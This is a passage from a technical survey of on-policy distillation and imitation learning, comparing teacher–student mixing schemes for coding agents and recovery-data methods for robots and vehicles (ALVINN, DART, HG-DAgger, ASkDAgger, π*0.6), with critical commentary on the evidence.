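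Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher on histories the student had reached itself. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With both mixed schemes, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. The rise is consistent with the student drifting into histories that the teacher's runs don't cover. But repetitive loops can also produce low divergence, so it is only indirect evidence of better behaviour.

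Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned one main cause to each unresolved run. Every method that used a teacher taught the smaller student to submit a patch in at least 97% of runs, so mixing was not responsible for that change. Among patches that failed, 20.3% had syntax or runtime errors after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 17.6% after on-policy distillation and 15.9% after the coin toss. Edits to the wrong file were least common under the handover scheme, at 15.7%, compared with 19% to 24% for the other three methods.

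The paper also reports that repetitive loops caused 44.3% of on-policy distillation's failures to produce a patch, compared with 22.7% for the coin toss. But on-policy distillation had only about seven such failures, and 44.3% of seven is not a whole number, so this comparison is weak evidence.

### An earlier test of the handover

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) handed control from the student to the expert at a turn drawn at random from 0 to 30. The expert then finished the task, and the student trained only on the expert's turns in runs that passed the tests. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then took over, found it and fixed it.

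The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already been trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it did not have a cold start. It resolved 31.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training on 961 handover runs and 961 further expert runs raised this to 39.0%. That was 23 more tasks than with training on 2,000 expert runs alone. Training on 3,000 expert runs reached 36.0%. The best result, 40.0%, came from 961 handover runs and 2,000 expert runs.

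This comparison isolates the value of the student's own histories better than the table above, because the expert, the loss and the filters were the same and the number of runs was nearly equal. The handover runs contained fewer turns to learn from, since training excluded the student's turns, but they added the expert's responses to situations that the student had created.

The student's own actions were much less useful as training targets. Training on fully on-policy runs, even those that passed the tests, barely helped a 7-billion-parameter student and severely harmed the larger one. When the larger student also trained on its own part of the handover runs, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%. Loops were a particular problem, since a run can loop many times and still solve an easy task. Keeping the 45 repetitive runs in the training data, fewer than 4% of the total, reduced the score to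 36.4%.

Lauffer and colleagues also report that later handovers helped more, with scores of 31.0% for handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. However, the largest difference is only eight tasks. A better reason to include late handovers is that, in a separate measurement, the student's histories began to move sharply away from the expert's after about turn 10, and the distance was still growing at the end of the run.

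*LLM4Cov* (2026) supports the main result on a different task, in which the model writes tests that a simulator runs. With the same simulator budget and dataset size, a student learned more from the teacher's repairs of states the student had reached than from the teacher's own runs. Later in training, the student's own repairs could be as useful for training as the teacher's, or more useful. The harm that Lauffer and colleagues found from training on self-generated targets may therefore depend on how good the student already is.

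### What the student's own histories add

A more recent paper, *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), applied on-policy distillation to one turn at a time. It kept the student's response on-policy and varied the source of the history. In *prefix replay*, the student continued a stored history from one of the teacher's runs. In the online version, the student responded at a random turn in one of its own runs.

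On SWE-bench Verified, the online version scored 57.7% and prefix replay 53.7%, each averaged over three training runs. With an older and weaker student, the scores were 20.3% and 17.1%, and on a web research benchmark they were 47.1% and 45.9%. Training on the student's own histories therefore seems to add between one and four points when the form of the loss stays the same.

*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* found instead that replaying teacher histories matched or improved on full on-policy distillation in search tasks and in mathematics with a Python tool, with no tool calls during student training. Its method favours early turns, where student and teacher histories differ least. When Hou and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, it scored 53.9%, about the same as ordinary replay. Early turns probably cover more of what matters in a short task than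 in one with tens or hundreds of turns.

Hou and colleagues' own method adds handover runs to the stored histories. It reached 59.5%, compared with 56.3% for on-policy distillation on every turn, and took 45% less time than an online method. But it also ignores the responses on which the teacher is least confident and replays only turns that later events showed to be important, so the improvement can't be credited to the handovers alone.

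### What the teacher's actions add

Li, Zheng and colleagues tested on-policy distillation in which either the teacher or the student was chosen at random to act on each turn. The teacher's share of turns fell from 100% to zero along a cosine curve over the first 80% of training. The teacher graded the student's text on the student's turns and wrote text for the student to imitate on its own. Average success across the three environments rose from 11.3% to 15.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, from 16.1% to 19.9% with 1.7 billion, and from 21.1% to 25.4% with 4 billion.

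Keeping the teacher's share fixed at 25%, 50% or 75% did not produce this gain. The middle student succeeded in 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, no better than when the teacher never took control. These students earned more partial credit, which suggests that they learned to imitate useful steps but not to finish tasks alone. Reducing the teacher's share to zero linearly gave 17.0%, well below the 19.9% for the cosine curve. It's hard to see why the shape of the curve should matter so much, so some of the gain may be luck.

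These results seem to conflict with those of Li, Qiang and colleagues, whose teacher never took fewer than 60% of the turns. One possible reason is that their teacher also wrote the correct action on the student's turns, so the student received a demonstration in every situation, including those it had caused.

*UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates two roles a teacher's action can play, steering the run and serving as a training target. The teacher steps in when it has little confidence in the student's proposed action. The intended share of turns the teacher takes falls from 30% to 5% during training. The table shows results for a student with 3 billion parameters.

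| Teacher's role, in addition to on-policy distillation | Household tasks in new settings, success (%) | Shopping score | Shopping success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Supplies targets but does not act | 84.3 | 77.6 | 69.0 |
| Acts but supplies no targets | 80.8 | 79.7 | 66.1 |
| Both, at random turns | 83.8 | 77.3 | 64.6 |
| Both, at low-confidence turns | 88.8 | 82.4 | 69.3 |
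| Both, with the share falling from 50% to 30% | 86.6 | 69.9 | 59.4 |

Where the paper gives standard deviations, they are mostly between 1 and 3 points and come from repeated evaluation, not repeated training, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, random mixing showed no benefit, while mixing at low-confidence turns did better than plain distillation in all three columns. Too much teacher help clearly hurt performance on the shopping task.

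A test without any training supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced one student action in each household task with the teacher's. The success rate rose from about 14% to 26% when they replaced a low-confidence action, but only to 16% when they chose the action at random.

Random mixing may have helped in Li, Zheng and colleagues' experiments because their students were much weaker than the one in the table. That student already succeeded in 85% of household tasks after plain distillation, so it had no cold-start problem.

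Even a severe cold start may not require the teacher to act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used two methods to train their collapsed student. In the first, the teacher carried out the first part of a successful run and the student finished it, with the teacher's part shrinking over time. In the second, the student always acted alone, but its runs stopped after a few turns at first and gradually became longer. Either method raised average success from 0.2% to between 18% and 19%, so limiting how far early mistakes could spread was apparently enough. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried both methods with students that had not collapsed, neither consistently beat plain on-policy distillation.

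Other methods leave the student in control and use the teacher's guidance more selectively. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher skip acceptable turns and gives less weight to turns where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. This improved success on household tasks in new settings by up to 13.3% relative to plain distillation. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) keeps a teacher's correction only if the student's next few turns then agree better with the teacher. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests with the 3-billion-parameter student, this method scored within about two points of plain distillation, although it needed extra runs to check each correction.

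## Evidence from robots and vehicles

A van that leaves the road may hit a tree, whereas a coding agent that breaks a file can start again from a clean copy of the repository. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to teach physical machines to recover from mistakes without letting them make many.

### Off-centre views of the road

Pomerleau recognised the problem in 1989 in *ALVINN*, which describes a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. The network took in a camera image and a coarse laser scan, and chose among 45 steering directions. It trained on 1,200 computer-drawn scenes that showed the road from many positions and angles. The van then followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train on real images while a person drove, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had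 to learn to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

One input to Pomerleau's driving network was its own earlier output indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have learned to copy the earlier output, just as a driving policy can learn to keep braking because it has just braked. To prevent this, Pomerleau gave the input random values early in training, and later removed it.

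The drawn scenes took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle curves performed poorly at a sharp bend. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* therefore uses live camera images as inputs and the human driver's steering as labels. Because a good driver stays in the centre of the lane, the software shifts each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show the road as it would look if the van had drifted. The version in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* makes 14 altered copies of each image, with random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and random rotations of up to 6 degrees.

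The software also gives each altered image a new label, assuming that the van should still reach the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose that point is 7 metres straight ahead, and the altered image places the van 1 metre to the right. The new label is then a left turn with a radius of (7² + 1²)/2 = 25 metres. The van can therefore stay in the centre of the road while the software produces off-centre views that no expert has to label.

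Each image and its 14 copies replaced 15 older examples in a buffer of 200. Without the buffer, a long straight stretch would have made the network forget how to take curves. Training took about 50 of these cycles, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road that were not in its training data.

These two papers do not compare the method with training on unaltered images, so they do not show how much the off-centre views contributed. The rise in speed since 1989 does not measure their effect either, because Pomerleau had also cut the hidden layer from 29 units to 5 and stopped using the laser scan for road following, and the van's computers had changed.

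Shifted images also cannot supply everything missing from a training drive. One network learned to steer by a ditch on the right-hand side of a dirt road, and swerved from side to side when it drove the road in the opposite direction. A typical four-minute training run contained few or no passing cars. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, added modelled examples of such rare events to the training set. After training on a two-mile stretch of highway, a network drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

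### Why DAgger is hard to run on a machine

Simple geometry gives the correct steering for a van that has drifted, but not the correct movement for a robot arm that has half-dropped a coffee cup. For most tasks, someone has to show the robot how to recover. DAgger's guarantee of linear error growth assumes that the learner can act freely and an expert labels every state it reaches.

Letting the learner control a real machine can be dangerous, especially in the early rounds, when the learner is at its worst. People also find it difficult to label the right actions when they are not controlling the machine. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, note that constantly switching between the expert's actions and the policy's can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard for a person to give good corrections. There can also be too many actions for a person to label one by one,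 since a robot arm that receives 50 commands per second needs 10,000 for a 200-second task.

### Adding noise while the expert drives

DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the expert, rather than the learner, in control of the robot during data collection. It adds random noise to the expert's actions, so the robot drifts a little and the expert has to bring it back. The demonstrations then include recoveries. Such noise can lead to states like those the learner's own mistakes produce, for the reasons given in the earlier analysis of perturbed collection.

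The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART compares the learner's actions with the expert's and computes the covariance of the differences, which describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. It then keeps the shape of this covariance but rescales its total size:

noise covariance = (α/T) × error covariance / (sum of the error variances).

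T is the number of steps, and α is an estimate of the final policy's total squared error over a run. If the learner's errors have a variance of 4 in one joint and 1 in another, and α/T is 10, the noise has a variance of 8 in the first joint and 2 in the second.

DART avoids the danger of letting a poor learner control the robot, but the engineer has to guess α before the final policy exists. Wang and Kantor object that a wrong guess means repeating the data collection, and that the expert has to control a robot that keeps deviating from their commands.

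### Letting the person decide when to take over

HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the learner drive while a person watches. The person takes over when the learner enters an unsafe state and hands control back once it is safe. The new training data come from the stretches when the person is driving. This avoids rapid switching of control between the two, and the person doesn't have to label actions while the learner drives.

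The person has to pay attention all the time, however, and the data match the learner's own states less closely than DAgger's would, because a long correction can take the robot far from where the learner would have gone. Some newer systems use force-feedback controls, which let a person feel what the robot is doing and nudge it without interrupting the policy. Wang and Kantor point out that the person is still responsible for staying close to the learner's behaviour.

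One paper tested HG-DAgger in two simulations in which a robot arm had to reach a target through narrow gaps. A motion planner replaced the human supervisor to make the experiments repeatable, and it intervened when the arm was about to collide or had stalled. In the simpler task, which used a flat arm with three links, a policy trained by behaviour cloning on 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of trials. One round of interventions raised this to 79.9%, and five rounds raised it to 87.3%. The paper does not make clear whether the behaviour-cloning policy also received the 100,000 extra training steps that the other policies did, so longer training may explain part of the first increase.

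Interventions did not help in the harder task, a realistic simulation of an arm reaching for a lever on an engine. The success rate was 58.0% with behaviour cloning, 57.4% after one round of interventions and 58.1% after two. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little opportunity to intervene. A person would probably have had even less opportunity than the planner, which could check the policy's planned actions for collisions.

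### Letting the robot ask

Another approach is for the robot to call on the teacher only when it needs help. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) developed ASkDAgger for robots with ready-made skills such as grasping and placing. The robot shows the teacher its plan whenever it is uncertain, and the teacher can approve the plan or demonstrate the right one by clicking on an image. The teacher can also relabel a wrong plan as a correct response to a different command. For example, if the robot was told to insert the red bolt but planned to pick up the yellow one, its plan can become a training example for a request for the yellow bolt.

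The user can choose the *sensitivity*, the share of the robot's mistakes that should lead to a query. Nobody checks the plans the robot carries out without asking, so ASkDAgger also asks about a random fraction of plans. It learns from the answers how the chance of a mistake depends on uncertainty, and uses this to estimate how many mistakes it misses. If the target is 90% and the robot asks about a random 20% of plans, the uncertainty threshold needs to catch only 87.5% of mistakes, because 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.9.

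In simulation, Luijkx and colleagues trained ten policies per task on 300 demonstrations each. ASkDAgger did as well as or better than two earlier query methods, SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and needed significantly fewer full demonstrations from the teacher. Its clearest advantage was on commands involving objects not named in the training commands. But those objects were sometimes in the training scenes as distractors, so the robot could pick one up by mistake and the teacher could relabel the attempt. The gain shows that relabelling is valuable, but it is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle objects it had never seen.

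The hardware test used a Franka arm that inserted bolts of four colours into seven positions on a 3D-printed engine. The system kept a high success rate while the policy learned over 150 demonstrations, and in the later stages most new examples were plans the teacher had simply approved. The method also stayed close to its target sensitivity. Luijkx and colleagues did not run another method on the arm for comparison. A second system, in which a four-legged Spot robot sorted rubbish, was only a demonstration.

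The bolt task also provides little evidence about compounding errors. For each command, the robot makes one decision about where to pick and where to place, and built-in routines then move the arm. A wrong choice has little effect on the next input, so the experiment mainly tests whether the robot asks at the right time. Luijkx and colleagues do not recommend the method for tasks that need rapid feedback. It works best when a teacher can judge a plan before the robot carries it out.

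### Matching the noise to the policy's errors

Wang and Kantor's own method, published in September 2026, starts from the interventions that HG-DAgger collects, so it still requires running the learner. It then produces extra recovery examples in software, without further runs with the expert. The software moves the robot's recorded position slightly off the expert's path and computes a smooth movement back, which becomes the label. Pomerleau's software similarly computed the steering for a shifted image.

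The size and direction of these displacements should match the policy's errors. The method finds the direction by comparing the policy's predicted actions with the expert's along the recorded path. Running the policy in a simulator and measuring how far it strays can give a misleading size, because the policy may pass an obstacle on the left where the expert passed on the right. The distance between the two paths is then a poor measure of the policy's accuracy.

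The method instead exploits how a *diffusion policy* works. Such a policy generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If the software adds only some noise to the expert's action and lets the policy remove it, the result lies between what the expert did and what the policy would do. Wang and Kantor run the simulated robot at 13 different noise levels and measure the typical deviation x from the recorded path. They then fit the curve

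x = Ws/[s + r(1 − s)],

where s is the share of noise, r is how strongly the expert's action pulls the robot back compared with the policy's pull, and W is the deviation when the policy has full control. If W = 5 and r = 4, a noise share of one half gives a deviation of only 1. The curve allows the method to estimate the larger value without letting the policy run freely. Wang and Kantor discard runs that diverge from the recorded path, which may make the estimate too low.

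The table shows success rates (%) on the flat-arm task. Noise sizes are multiples of the typical joint movement in one time step.

| Training data added to the demonstrations | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions only (HG-DAgger) | 79.9 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Interventions and noise of size 2 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| Interventions and noise of size 4 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Interventions and noise of size 16 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
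| Interventions and calibrated noise | 82.0 | 86.5 | 89.3 |

Averaged over all five rounds, calibrated noise beat plain interventions by 2.8 points. Noise of size 4 did equally well, so calibration removed the need to search for the right size but did not improve on the best fixed size. Large noise helped in the first round but hurt performance by the fifth, presumably because a better policy makes smaller errors and no longer needs training on how to recover from large ones.

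On the engine task, calibrated noise reached 68.8% after one round, 11 points above plain interventions, but only 63.4% after two. With three repetitions of each, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points if the runs were independent, so the gain is uncertain. The policy also uses camera images, but the method changes the robot's recorded joint positions without changing the images to match. Pomerleau's software did change the images, which is much easier for a flat road than for a cluttered engine room.

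### Building recovery data from existing demonstrations

The second paper of September 2026, by Park and Lee, uses no interventions. Its policies predict 20 actions at a time. When the software has altered the recorded joint positions, it supervises only the last ten actions, so the policy can use the first ten to return to the path. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the original labels for all 20 actions, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the disturbance.

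Park and Lee tested six types of policy on 51 simulated tasks. Without their training method, the policies' average success rates ranged from 48% to 59%. The method raised these averages by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points, while ordinary noise augmentation changed them by −3.1 to +3.2. Park and Lee also started the policies from states that the original versions had drifted into. With the method, four of the six moved closer to the demonstrated positions, and the other two drifted away less than their original versions had.

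The size of the improvement is less certain, because the reported scores use the best noise setting for each task. With 50 trials and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 7 points. If four settings were equally good, choosing the highest score would add about 7 points by chance. Unless Park and Lee chose the settings on separate trials, part of the gain could come from this selection.

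Predicting several actions at once may matter more than either kind of noise. On the same tasks, a policy that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of trials, and the best of five methods for making such policies more robust reached 9.8%. All the results come from simulated robots that receive exact positions instead of camera images, with one variation of each task.

### Robots fine-tuned on their own work

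Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has tested fine-tuning on a larger scale with real robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes a model that controls two robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempted the task itself. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct mistakes.

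Amin and colleagues use a value function to judge a robot's actions, rather than asking someone for the correct action at every step. They train it to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for failure. Comparing its predictions before and after a series of actions shows whether those actions helped. If it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, an *advantage* of 20. The software marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the data with these marks as an extra input, and at deployment the software sets this input to positive.

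This design avoids some problems with earlier fine-tuning methods. The value function learns from the recorded outcomes of complete attempts, so, unlike the value functions discussed earlier, it isn't trained partly on its own estimates. Each round keeps all the data for the task and restarts both networks from their pre-trained versions. Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped avoid drift, which agrees with what Wolf and colleagues saw when they retrained language models against new reward models.

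On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. A third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

Throughput depends on both speed and success. Halving the failure rate is enough to double throughput only if the robot originally failed at least two-thirds of the time. If it failed less often than that and throughput still doubled, it must also have become faster. Amin and colleagues say that human corrections mostly fix large mistakes and cannot improve overall speed, partly because taking over disrupts the robot's work. Any gain in speed therefore probably came from learning which recorded actions made quick progress.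 Their software still marks every human correction as positive, although they acknowledge that corrections vary in quality.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of on-policy data. The closest baseline is the same pre-trained model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. The final model adds both the robot's own attempts and human corrections, so their effects can't be separated. It also learns from positive and negative marks, whereas the baseline's fine-tuning treated every demonstrated action as positive. None of the listed baselines received an equal amount of extra demonstrations instead. Lauffer and colleagues made nearly that comparison for coding agents, where extra runs are much easier to collect than on a physical robot. Comparisons with the company's older models are even harder to interpret, because the newer models have a larger network and more training data.

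Amin and colleagues compared different ways of learning from the same robot data, and their method clearly outperformed a more conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. The result therefore depends on how the policy learns from the robot's own experience as well as on the experience itself.

The company also built the model, chose the tasks and ran the evaluation, and people judged which attempts succeeded. The long runs show that the trained robots could keep working, but running time alone doesn't show how many drinks they spoiled or how long an earlier version would have lasted.

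A stronger test would use the same robot throughout and fine-tune three copies of the same base model on equal hours of new data, one on demonstrations, one on autonomous attempts, and one on attempts with human corrections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 attempts with each copy. At 200 seconds per espresso, that is about 11 hours of continuous work per copy, not counting time to clean up and reset the machine.
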